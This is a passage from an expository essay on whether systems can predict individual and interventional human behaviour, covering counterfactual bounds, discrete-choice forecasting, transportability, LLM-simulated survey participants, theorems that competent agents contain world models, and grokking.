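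The range is even wider for the woman who got B and didn't sign. She is one of the 60% who refuse B, and between 20% and 60% of the whole population would refuse B but accept A, so her chance of signing after A was between 33% and 100%. A click table would give A's average, 60%, which is correct if the two reactions are unrelated. The website's click rates are much lower, 15% for A and 10% for B, so a visitor who ignored B would have between a 6% and a 17% chance of clicking on A. The ambiguity is therefore less serious for a typical advertisement.

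Recording more about people can narrow the range. Kallus computes the range within each group and averages the results. Among both past signers and newcomers, between 20% and 40% would sign only after A, so the overall range shrinks from 20–60% to 20–40%. Kallus proves that some uncertainty remains unless, in practically every group, everyone responds the same way to at least one of the messages.

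We can also close the gap by assuming that A never puts off anyone whom B would have persuaded. Exactly 20% of people would then sign only after A. The experiment could contradict this assumption, for example if newcomers signed more often after B, but it couldn't confirm it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a more extreme case, a fully deterministic model, in which the facts about interventions settle all the counterfactual ones. Models of people are rarely fully deterministic.

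### What repeated measurements add

We can observe what a person did under the treatment she got, but never what she would have done at the same moment under a different one. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

Researchers could send the woman message A a week later. If she signs, that is some evidence that she would have signed had she received A the first time, but only if message B no longer affects her and nothing else relevant about her has changed. B may have made her think about the cause, or she may have since talked to a friend who signed. Sending half the participants the messages in the opposite order lets researchers estimate the average effect of order, but not its effect on her.

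Suppose she gets 200 petitions over several years, half with A's style of wording and half with B's, in random order, and she signs 60 of the first half and 40 of the second. Unlike the charity's original trial, this shows that A's style works better on her in particular. Yet for any one petition she refused in B's style, the chance that she would have signed it in A's style is again between 33% and 100%. It is 33% if she signs the same 40% of petitions in either style and another 20% only in A's, and 100% if the two styles work on entirely different topics. The problem now applies to occasions instead of people. It would disappear only if she always reacted to a given message in the same way, and then showing her each message once would have been enough.

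Nobody can therefore directly test whether a system is right about what one person would have done on one occasion. A claim can be proved wrong if it falls outside the possible range, as a 10% chance would for the woman who refused B. Two systems with different answers inside the range may make the same predictions for every experiment anyone could run.

Researchers can test whether a system correctly predicts how an intervention would change people's behavior. To show that the system goes beyond response statistics, they should test an intervention that nobody tried in the training data, since a table of results from randomized experiments already covers the others. The predictions should also be about people described as narrowly as the experiment allows, and they should beat a baseline that predicts no change. This test measures accuracy about interventions, the second level of Pearl's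 causal hierarchy, rather than about counterfactuals, the third.

### Forecasting what nobody has tried

Economists have long needed predictions of this kind, because governments want to know what a policy will do before they adopt it. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models then in use couldn't provide them. These models summarized how people behaved under past policies, but people behave partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships that the models measured. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a regression of inflation on unemployment. When governments tried to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, people came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship no longer held.

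Random assignment doesn't protect against this. Suppose a shop tests the line "last day of the sale" on one day a month, and it raises purchases from 2% to 3% of visitors. That result is a correct interventional average. The shop then shows the line every day, customers notice that the sale never ends, and purchases go back to 2%. A bandit can cause the same change because it shows a successful message more and more often. The decline will eventually appear in the bandit's counts, but it can't be predicted from them.

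The remedy implied by Lucas's argument is to estimate what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's tastes and the limits on their choices, and then work out what they would choose under the new policy. This still assumes that tastes don't change with the policy.

Daniel McFadden had begun a famous test of this approach before Lucas published his critique. In the early 1970s, while the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco, he set out to forecast how many people would use it. Planners usually relied on gravity models, which predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models had no good way to handle a new kind of transport. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine (2002) that his team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel." The team surveyed individual travelers and modeled how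 each person's choice depended on things like cost, waiting time and the distance to a bus stop.

His method, the multinomial logit model, gives each option a score V based on its attributes. The probability of choosing an option is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. With only two options, this is the same curve as in the Rasch model. In an invented example, the score falls by 0.04 for every minute of travel and by 0.4 for every dollar. A 30-minute car trip costing $2.50 scores −2.2, and a 50-minute bus trip costing $1 scores −2.4, so 55% of people drive and 45% take the bus. A new train that takes 40 minutes and costs $2 also scores −2.4. The model predicts that 38% will drive, 31% will take the bus and 31% will take the train, although no one in the data has taken a train.

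The same formula can fail badly. If the new option were the old bus in a different color, it would also score −2.4, and the model would predict that adding it reduces driving from 55% to 38%. The model can forecast a new option because it treats the option as a set of attributes, but it predicts poorly when those attributes don't show that two options are near-duplicates.

McFadden's team made its forecast from surveys before BART opened, then interviewed the same people again in 1975:

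| Share of trips to work | BART | Bus | Carpool | Driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 6.3% | 14.9% | 22.9% | 55.8% |
| Actual | 6.2% | 12.2% | 21.7% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden's figure was almost exactly right, but he says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. The errors for buses and driving alone were also much larger than the error for BART, so the model is better described as accurate to within about four percentage points.

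Even that is better than most forecasts of this kind. Don Pickrell studied ten federally funded American rail projects and found that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average (Transfers Magazine, 2019). An article in Access Magazine suggests that few later forecasts for American rail systems came close to the actual counts, even though planners could have used McFadden's models. Some of those forecasts may have reflected optimism about the projects more than any weakness in the methods.

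### A subsidy absent from the data

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, compared their predictions with the results of a randomized experiment. From 1997, Mexico's PROGRESA program paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about a quarter of a family's income. For the evaluation, the program covered 320 randomly chosen villages, while 186 others served as controls.

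Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of how parents decide about having children and sending them to school, using only families in the control villages and families in the other villages before subsidy payments began. None of these families had ever been paid for school attendance, so there was no past subsidy to extrapolate from, and Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. If a child could earn 10 pesos a day, going to school costs the family 10 pesos, and a subsidy of 4 pesos reduces that cost to 6. Comparing families whose children could earn different wages therefore provides evidence of how parents would respond to the subsidy. The method assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso their child earns, which Todd and Wolpin couldn't test with data from before the program.

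The model then predicted attendance in the subsidized villages in 1998. It predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys aged 12 to 15 would attend school, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. For children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, it overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points.

Predicting the effect of the subsidy is a harder test than predicting the attendance rate. For girls in the subsidized villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points, within the experiment's estimates of 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar increase for boys, but the experiment found smaller effects, usually not statistically significant. The model could still get the boys' attendance rate right because its predictions without the subsidy tended to be a few points too low, and the exaggerated effect roughly made up the difference.

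Todd and Wolpin, unlike McFadden, made their predictions after the experiment had produced its results, but they didn't use those results to fit the model. They also used the model to predict the effects of programs Mexico had not tried, such as doubling the subsidy or paying a single bonus for finishing junior secondary school. The click table can't produce predictions of this kind. But the PROGRESA experiment supports these predictions only indirectly, and less strongly the more a program differs from the one Mexico tested.

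### Carrying an effect to another population

In other cases, the intervention is familiar but the people are new. In the earlier example with young and old readers, reweighting by age handled a change of audience, but only because each age group kept reacting in the same way. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) give general rules for such cases in *External Validity*. They define transportability as a "license to transfer causal effects" from experiments in one population to another that researchers can only observe.

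Whether reweighting is valid depends on why the populations differ. Suppose a message persuades 30% of heavy readers and 10% of light readers on one website, where 20% of visitors count as heavy readers. The average is 14%. On a second website, 50% of visitors count as heavy readers. If its visitors read more, and heavy and light readers react as before, reweighting correctly gives 20%. If the two sites instead have the same kind of visitors and the second uses a lower cutoff for "heavy", the right answer is still 14%, and reweighting makes the forecast worse. The recorded percentages are identical in both cases, so an analyst can't decide whether to reweight from them alone.

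A difference can also arise after the message goes out. Suppose 40% of people open a campaign email and 25% of those sign, so 10% sign overall. If 60% of people on another list open such emails, the forecast for that list is 15%, assuming openers on both lists are equally easy to persuade. That assumption might be false if the extra openers have time to spare but little interest in the cause.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent these assumptions in selection diagrams. Arrows show which variables influence which, and an extra marker points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Unmarked variables are assumed to work the same way in both. From a diagram, their method determines whether an effect can be carried over and, if so, which measurements to take in each population and how to combine them. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*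 (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) extends this to arbitrary diagrams and gives examples where no transfer is possible. If people in the new population react differently to the message for reasons nobody has recorded, the effect there can't be worked out from the old experiment.

Campaign ads are plausibly such a case. Hewitt and colleagues suggested that an ad's effect depends on what the opponent has just said, so the marker would point directly at the voter's reaction. An analyst could still transfer the result by measuring the opponent's attacks and running experiments under different kinds of attack. A neural network trained on one election has no diagram to inspect, but its forecasts for the next election depend on the same kind of assumption.

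### Confounding in simulated participants

A researcher can describe a person and a message to a language model, ask how the person would react, then change the message and ask again. But the description never covers everything about the person, and the model may fill in the rest differently when the message changes.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer looking at one of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised the price in the prompt, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. Any conclusions a real shopper draws from a high price are part of its effect, but the new price can't change what she paid last month, so the simulation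 was in effect comparing different shoppers in different shops.

The resulting demand curve was implausible. As prices rose, simulated purchases first rose and then fell, whereas purchases among 991 real participants fell steadily. Gui and Toubia explain this with Pearl's first two levels. The prompt "the product is priced at $5" can mean that someone set the price to $5 or that the price happened to be $5, and the two readings have different correct answers. Language models learn mostly from text about the world as it happened, so they may well answer the second. A better model wouldn't fully solve this, because no model can give two different correct answers to the same prompt.

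Adding more facts to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, simulated customers always bought Coke if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In a larger test on data from other participants, Gui and Toubia started with 14 demographic facts about each person and gradually added psychological measures, up to 30 facts in total. The simulation's error first fell and then rose.

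Describing the experiment itself helped more. In the new prompt, the model had to predict the behavior of a customer who would see one randomly drawn price. This reduced the average error in purchase probability from 53 to 40 percentage points. The new prompt also changed the model's role from customer to expert forecaster, so the statement about random prices may not account for the whole improvement.

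Training on human answers helped far more. The error on product types left out of training fell to 13 points with the original prompt and to 11 when both training and testing described the random prices. When Gui and Toubia added unrelated records of Amazon purchases to the training data, the error rose to 23 points with the original prompt but only to 12 with the description. The description seems to help a model distinguish experimental data from data on ordinary purchases.

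### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A simulation can give realistic answers and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 30% to 35%. A model that predicts 40% before the message and 45% after is ten points off both times but gets the five-point effect right. A model that predicts 32% both times is within three points of the real answers but predicts no effect.

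Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how well language models predicted individual answers and the effects of 11 climate messages and exercises, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. Their errors on the effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, roughly 9 points compared with 4. The regressions had the advantage of being trained on human responses from the study, and the three language models were small and fairly old, so newer models might do better. But across countries, more realistic answers went with only slightly more accurate effects (a correlation of 0.10).

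Choosing a prompt for its realism could make predictions of effects worse. Showing the models examples of similar respondents gave the most realistic answers but increased the error on effects in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on how much people would actually do for the environment rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that had the models reason from values to beliefs to behavior reduced the errors on effects to between 5 and 6 points overall. Researchers with data only from untreated people could not have seen this, and would have picked the worse prompt if they had chosen by realism.

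The models also linked attitudes to actions too closely. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action (0.11), while in GPT-4o mini's answers the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji reversed the arguments in three of the interventions, predicted attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. The models' predictions of behavior therefore seem to have depended very little on the messages' arguments.

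This makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that training on past experiments brought predictions for entirely new studies 26% closer to the distribution of human answers. The training did transfer to new situations, but predictions can match human answers more closely without better estimating how those answers change between conditions. Gui and Toubia cite 11 behavioral economics experiments in which simulations predicted individuals well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

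Predicting the result of an experiment is different from reproducing it with simulated people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 30 classic social experiments that tests the two separately. A model first predicts the direction of an intervention's effect, then simulates the participants one by one, using only the information available to each. The hypothesis is that small errors in the individual steps add up, so a model that predicts the right direction can still produce the wrong one in simulation.

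A close match between simulated and human effects may be weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares simulations with a "zero reference", which predicts that every intervention has no effect. Suppose a human experiment finds an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and researchers accept a simulation if it is reliably within 0.20 of the human result. The 90% interval for the human effect runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, which is entirely within 0.20 of zero, so the zero reference passes.

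They applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from an archive of 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 matched the human effect in 58 of them, but a prediction of zero effect also matched in 42 of those 58. A simulation that did not respond to the interventions but had as much random noise as GPT-4 would be expected to match about 61.

GPT-4 did better than this comparison suggests. It matched the human effect in 16 cases where a prediction of zero failed, while the unresponsive simulation would be expected to do so fewer than two times. Its predicted effects also correlated with the real ones at 0.81. Its main error was in the size of the effects. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions using the other studies in the archive, the reduction in squared error compared with predicting zero rose from 10% to 66%. GPT-4 therefore has some accuracy about interventions, in that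 it beats a forecast of no change, but the archive can't show how much of that accuracy would carry over to experiments unlike these.

Shao and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments in which participants learned how many others support action on climate change. The model's predictions matched the measured effects on people's intentions in three of four comparisons, but a reference prediction of no effect matched in all four. On an index of beliefs about what other people think and do, the simulated participants changed by 0.065 standard deviations and the real ones by 0.351. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasize this gap after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

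Each simulated participant in that test answered both with and without the message, in separate sessions, which no real participant can do. A researcher could use the same method on the charity's petition to find the exact share of simulated people who sign after A but not after B. The coin-toss experiment, with past signers and newcomers counted separately, could show that this share is wrong if it fell outside 20% to 40%, but it couldn't show whether a simulation that gave 25% was more accurate than one that gave 35%.

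## Theorems on when general competence requires a model

Most of the tests so far judge a system by its predictions, but some systems, such as an app that only chooses which reminder to send next, never state one. A few researchers have tried to prove what such a system must contain if it reliably achieves its goals. If their proofs apply to goals that involve people, a capable enough system will contain a model of people whether or not its designers wanted one.

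### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Taken at face value, the title implies that a program good at keeping customers calm must be a model of those customers.

The theorem itself is much weaker, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*. Conant and Ashby proved, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to a given state in the same way. They then interpreted this fixed rule as a model, but the rule may assign the same action to every state. For example, if one recorded apology calmed every caller to a help desk, a machine that played it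 to all of them would be a perfect regulator and, on their interpretation, a model of the callers.

Richens and Everitt (2024) make the same criticism in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Both papers are attempts by Google DeepMind researchers to prove something closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title.

### Reading probabilities off choices

The 2025 theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment with a finite number of states. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In this paper, a world model is any approximation of these transition probabilities with limited error.

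Suppose the environment is a person, Omar, who is learning Spanish with an app. The app can send him a plain reminder or a warning that he is about to lose his streak of daily practice. If he is idle, a plain reminder gets him to practice with probability P = 0.3.

A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting Omar to practice and then to invite a friend, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For an agent with failure rate δ, the chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1−δ) times that of the best possible strategy. If the best strategy succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent must succeed at least 30% of the time. The definition does not depend on how engineers built or trained the agent.

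To find P, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals. The agent first takes action L or R, and must then send Omar five plain reminders, each while he is idle. If it took L, it succeeds when at most k of the reminders work, and if it took R, it succeeds when more than k work.

| k | At most k work | More than k work | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 83% | R |
| 1 | 53% | 47% | L |
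| 2 | 84% | 16% | L |

An optimal agent switches from R to L at k = 1, so an observer who sees only these choices can estimate P as 1/5, or 0.2. Longer goals give better estimates. With 50 reminders, the chance that at most k work is 45% for k = 14 and 57% for k = 15, so the agent switches at k = 15 and the observer estimates P as 15/50, or 0.30.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse bet, but only when that bet's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. With 50 reminders, such an agent must still choose R for every k up to 13 and L for every k from 16 on. It therefore switches to L at k = 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32.

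Each reminder uses up two sub-goals, one for sending it when Omar is idle and one for its result, and the first action uses another. Goals with N attempts therefore have depth 2N + 1. The general result is that the estimate differs from P by at most

√(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.32 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, and 0.10 at depth 101, which allows 50. When δ is zero, it equals the standard error of a rate measured in N trials. An agent that is optimal for goals with 50 attempts must therefore encode the rate about as precisely as a survey of 50 people would measure it.

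The estimate isn't very precise for rare events. If 1% of people click on a message, the most likely result of showing it 50 times is no clicks. An optimal agent then takes L even at k = 0, and the estimate is zero. Upworthy's headlines had click rates of around 1%, so an agent would have to be competent at goals with thousands of attempts before the theorem guaranteed that it encoded the differences between those rates.

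Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. For goals of depth 200, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents already planned with a learned model, so the experiment tests the recovery method and gives no independent evidence that competent agents need a model.

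### Agents that pursue only the next step

The error bound is useless at depth 1, which could mean either that short-sighted agents need no world model or that the proof is too weak to show that they do. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem. They prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

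Suppose the app's goal is for Omar to practice at the next step, and it sends the streak warning instead of the plain reminder. An observer can infer only that the warning works at least as well as the reminder. The warning might work 40% of the time and the reminder 30%, or the rates might be 0.2% and 0.1%. Both might even be 50%, since either action is then optimal. The proof relies on this last case. For any set of choices, there is an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so the choices are optimal, and any given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1.

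The two-message bandit is short-sighted in this sense because it is designed to get a click from each showing, although it also experiments. Yet it stores its estimated click rates, 0.153 and 0.104, where anyone can read them. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which is about what an optimal agent's choices reveal. Once the counts show which message is better, an engineer could replace them with the instruction "show A", and the site would get just as many clicks if the rates stayed the same.

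The bandit's table also fits the paper's definition of a world model, because it approximates the probability of a click after each message. Even in the experiment with 20 states, the recovered model is a larger table of 2,000 probabilities. So proving that an agent contains a world model in this sense does not prove that it has gone beyond response statistics.

### Changed environments

The 2025 theorem covers new goals in a fixed environment. Transfer to new people and situations usually involves a changed environment, which Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem covers.

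The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and whose score depends on that decision and on other variables. A researcher changes the environment by intervening on one or more variables, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible expected score. The theorem is that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact.

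This proof also uses the point where a decision flips. Suppose a forecaster scores a point for correctly predicting whether Omar will practice tonight, and he practices 70% of the time when he gets a streak warning. The researcher announces that, with probability r, Omar will lose his phone and be unable to practice, and otherwise he will get the warning. His chance of practicing is then 0.7 × (1−r), which falls below one half when r passes 0.286. If the forecaster switches from "yes" to "no" at that point, the researcher can calculate the original probability as 0.5/(1−0.286), or 0.70. Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover how all the variables that affect the score influence one another, including variables the agent can't observe.

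One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor has to judge their risks without first experimenting on them. To do this well for many different treatments, the doctor needs to know how each treatment affects the underlying diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem has an exception for finely balanced cases. If a message makes half its readers warmer toward a charity and the other half cooler by the same amount, average support doesn't change. An agent whose score depends only on the average can then be optimal without encoding that the message affects anyone.

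This result strengthens the earlier rules for transporting effects between populations, which determine what causal knowledge a forecaster needs if they rely only on causal assumptions. The theorem also applies to a neural network that may use other regularities in its data. If the network succeeds under all the changes the theorem covers, its decisions encode the causal model, regardless of how it learned to make them.

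Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, using an abstract version of the following case. Suppose that after a plain reminder, Omar is cheerful and does his lesson quickly 60% of the time, and is gloomy and slow the other 40%. An app whose goal is a cheerful, fast Omar can plan with these percentages alone. Then a redesign makes the lessons slow for everyone. Omar's mood will get worse if slow lessons make him gloomy, but it will stay the same if his mood determined his speed. The percentages fit both explanations, so an app could be optimal for every goal under the old design and still be unable to predict the effect of the redesign.

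### Predicting a person and persuading one

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score. The assumption holds for a forecaster who predicts whether Omar will practice but has no contact with him. It fails for an app that sends him reminders, because the app's score depends on how he reacts to them. Their theorem therefore covers predicting people but not persuading them. They made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expected that others could remove it.

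In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop the assumption that an agent's actions don't affect its environment, an effect they call "mediation". They prove that agents that can adapt to changed environments must still have learned the causal model, and they provide an algorithm for extracting it. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that changes how other drivers behave by taking up space in a lane. An app that persuades people is in a similar position, since the people it affects also determine whether it succeeds.

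The 2025 theorem on new goals does not need this assumption, because its agents act on their environment at every step. However, some of its other premises fit people badly.

### When part of the person is hidden

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state of the environment. An app can detect whether Omar opened a message, but not whether he is motivated or what he believes about his streak.

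*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments with hidden states and to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one half could toss a fair coin between L and R every time, so its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

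The result recovers the probabilities of states that the agent can't see, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. Suppose the goal concerns the first 50 reminders that reach Omar while he is motivated, and the app bets on whether at most k of them will get him to practice. The app doesn't need to detect when he is motivated. There is no deadline, so if it sends reminders at random times, 50 will eventually reach him in that state. For the bet, the app needs only the probability that a reminder works on Omar when he is motivated. It can even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

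The guarantee may not hold if the goals instead refer to what the app can observe. Cifuentes notes that in the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without encoding any of the transition probabilities. Engineers normally have clicks and practice sessions to train on, but no records of when users were motivated. The extension therefore applies most clearly to a kind of agent that engineers would find hard to train or test.

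In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) starts from what the agent observes. He concludes that good performance does not generally reveal the hidden states' transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce identical observations. But good performance does require memory, because the agent has to distinguish histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions.

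Suppose a streak warning works 80% of the time if Omar ignored yesterday's message and 20% of the time if he answered it. The app bets on whether the next warning will work. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it has to bet the same way after both, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random. When both histories are equally common, it bets on the less likely outcome half the time. Those bets win 20% of the time instead of the best achievable 80%, which is a 75% loss by Nayebi's formula, so the average loss is 37.5%. Any app with a lower average loss must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory.

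Nayebi calls this "belief-like memory". In control theory, a belief is the agent's own probability distribution over hidden states, so the term does not imply that the app represents anything Omar believes. A memory of whether he answered yesterday's message would be enough to qualify.

### People who change

The theorem on new goals also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The method depends on both assumptions because it repeats the same attempt many times.

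Omar may well react differently to his fiftieth reminder than to his first. An engineer could try to fix this by including the number of past reminders in the description of his state. The probability for each state might then be constant, but Omar can never go back to having received no reminders, so the app can't repeat the attempt. The same problem arises if he learns something he doesn't forget or deletes the app.

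The premises are more realistic if the environment is a stream of new learners who each get one reminder. Every attempt then starts from the same state, and the probabilities stay fixed as long as the population does. But the P that an observer recovers is now the share of new learners who practice after a reminder. Like the click rates in the bandit's table, it is an average over people, and it doesn't show how any one of them would react to a second reminder.

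### How general the agent has to be

As stated, the theorem requires the agent to be competent at every goal up to depth n, and there are an enormous number of these. The proof uses far fewer, about one for each possible value of k. Cifuentes also shows that each goal can be a choice between two sequences, such as one reminder that works and s reminders in a row that fail.

For Omar, the chance that one reminder works is 0.3. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. An optimal agent therefore bets on the failures when s is 3 and on the success when s is 4. These two choices alone show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

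Nayebi weakens the requirement in another way. The agent only needs low average regret over a set of test goals, so it can fail badly at a few of them.

The remaining goals are still unusual for a commercial system. Half of each either-or goal is a bet that people will not respond. An app trained only to increase practice never has to make such a bet, so it might be excellent at its job without meeting the premise.

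Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. This limit matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to build systems that barely model humans. An agent that is competent at long sequences of goals about people's reactions must encode those reactions, so the proposal can't work for such an agent. An agent that designs transistors may never face such goals, in which case the theorems don't require it to encode anything about people. This fits Shah's view that the task mostly determines how much a system models humans.

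### Recovery, use and minds

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An engineer could list the best first action for each of the bets on 50 reminders, just as she could copy the Rasch model's predictions into a table. An observer could still recover P = 0.30 from the list, although looking up an action in it involves no planning with that probability.

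Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which other researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. These researchers found an internal representation of the board, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match. The engineer's list contains no such representation.

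An agent can also have a model and use it badly. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind tests for language models, distinguishes predicting what another agent will do from acting well on that prediction. A system that plans poorly may fail at so many goals that its choices don't reveal what it has learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore underestimate an agent's knowledge.

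These theorems don't require the model to represent minds. In the examples here, Omar is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and the proof would be the same for a vending machine. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses "ToM-0" for an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment. A ToM-1 agent predicts what its partner will do and chooses its own action to fit, but the "belief" the paper attributes to it is only the partner's predicted action.

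The theorem about changed environments comes closest to a result about minds, because its causal model can include hidden variables. Suppose researchers could change what Omar believes about his streak, and a forecaster told of each change predicted his behavior almost perfectly. If the other premises also held, the forecaster's decisions would have to encode how that belief affects his practice. But the researchers would have supplied the belief variable themselves when they described the interventions. If they intervened only by sending him messages, a variable for "has received the message" might fit the forecaster's decisions equally well.

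## Whether networks pass from stored cases to a general rule at a definite point

The theorems on world models describe agents that are already competent and don't cover how a network becomes competent during training. A network might first store its training cases one by one and later replace them with a rule that also covers new cases. If this switch came at a definite point, that point would be a natural place to draw the line between response statistics and a human model. In experiments on small artificial tasks, the switch is sometimes sudden, sometimes gradual and sometimes temporary, and it may never happen if the training cases are too few or too similar.

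### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the best-known example of a sudden switch. They trained networks on small datasets generated by mathematical rules. Some networks got every training example right but did no better than chance on held-back examples. With much more training on the same data, their accuracy on the held-back examples rose to 100%. Smaller datasets required more training.

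A standard task of this kind is addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 makes 37 because the count returns to zero after 112. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a trained network solves the rest using trigonometry, in effect adding angles around a circle. They also found that this mechanism grows smoothly during training, although accuracy on new sums jumps.

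Accuracy can jump even when the network changes smoothly, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score. Suppose that for a new sum, the stored cases give a wrong answer a score of 10, while the general mechanism's score for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 20. The network is wrong until that score passes 10 and right from then on. The suddenness therefore depends partly on what the researcher measures.

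### When a general rule becomes cheaper

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the general mechanism eventually takes over. They call a mechanism that turns inputs into answers a circuit. Training rewards confident correct answers, which require larger weights, but usually also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A circuit that gets the same confidence from smaller weights is more efficient, and training gradually strengthens it while weakening the less efficient one. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn.

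The memorizing circuit has to store something for each new case, so its cost rises with the size of the dataset. The general circuit already handles new cases, so its cost stays the same. Here are some invented costs, with one unit for each stored case and 400 for the full rule:

| Training cases | Store every case | Rough rule plus exceptions | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 110 | 400 |
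| 500 | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 400 |

If a network must either store every case or learn the full rule, learning the rule is more efficient above 400 cases. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size.

Varma and colleagues tested the idea on modular addition by measuring how large a network's weights had to be to memorize the answers and to use the general method. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks using the general method did not. The theory also predicts that a network should lose the rule if it continues training on too few cases. To test this, they took networks that had reached 100% accuracy on new sums and trained them further on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on new sums fell to nearly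 zero, and this size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

Near the critical size, the result can be a mixture. Of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums. Many others stayed there for a very long time before they generalized fully.

The theory is incomplete, since grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that training has other effects that also favor efficient circuits. They also point out that a sharp jump depends on having no circuits between the memorizing one and the general one. The third column of the table shows the effect of an intermediate circuit. A rough rule takes 100 units and covers 80% of cases, and the network stores the other 20% as exceptions. This is the most efficient option between 125 and 1,500 cases, so accuracy on new cases rises in two steps instead of one. With dozens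 of rough rules of varying quality, it would rise gradually.

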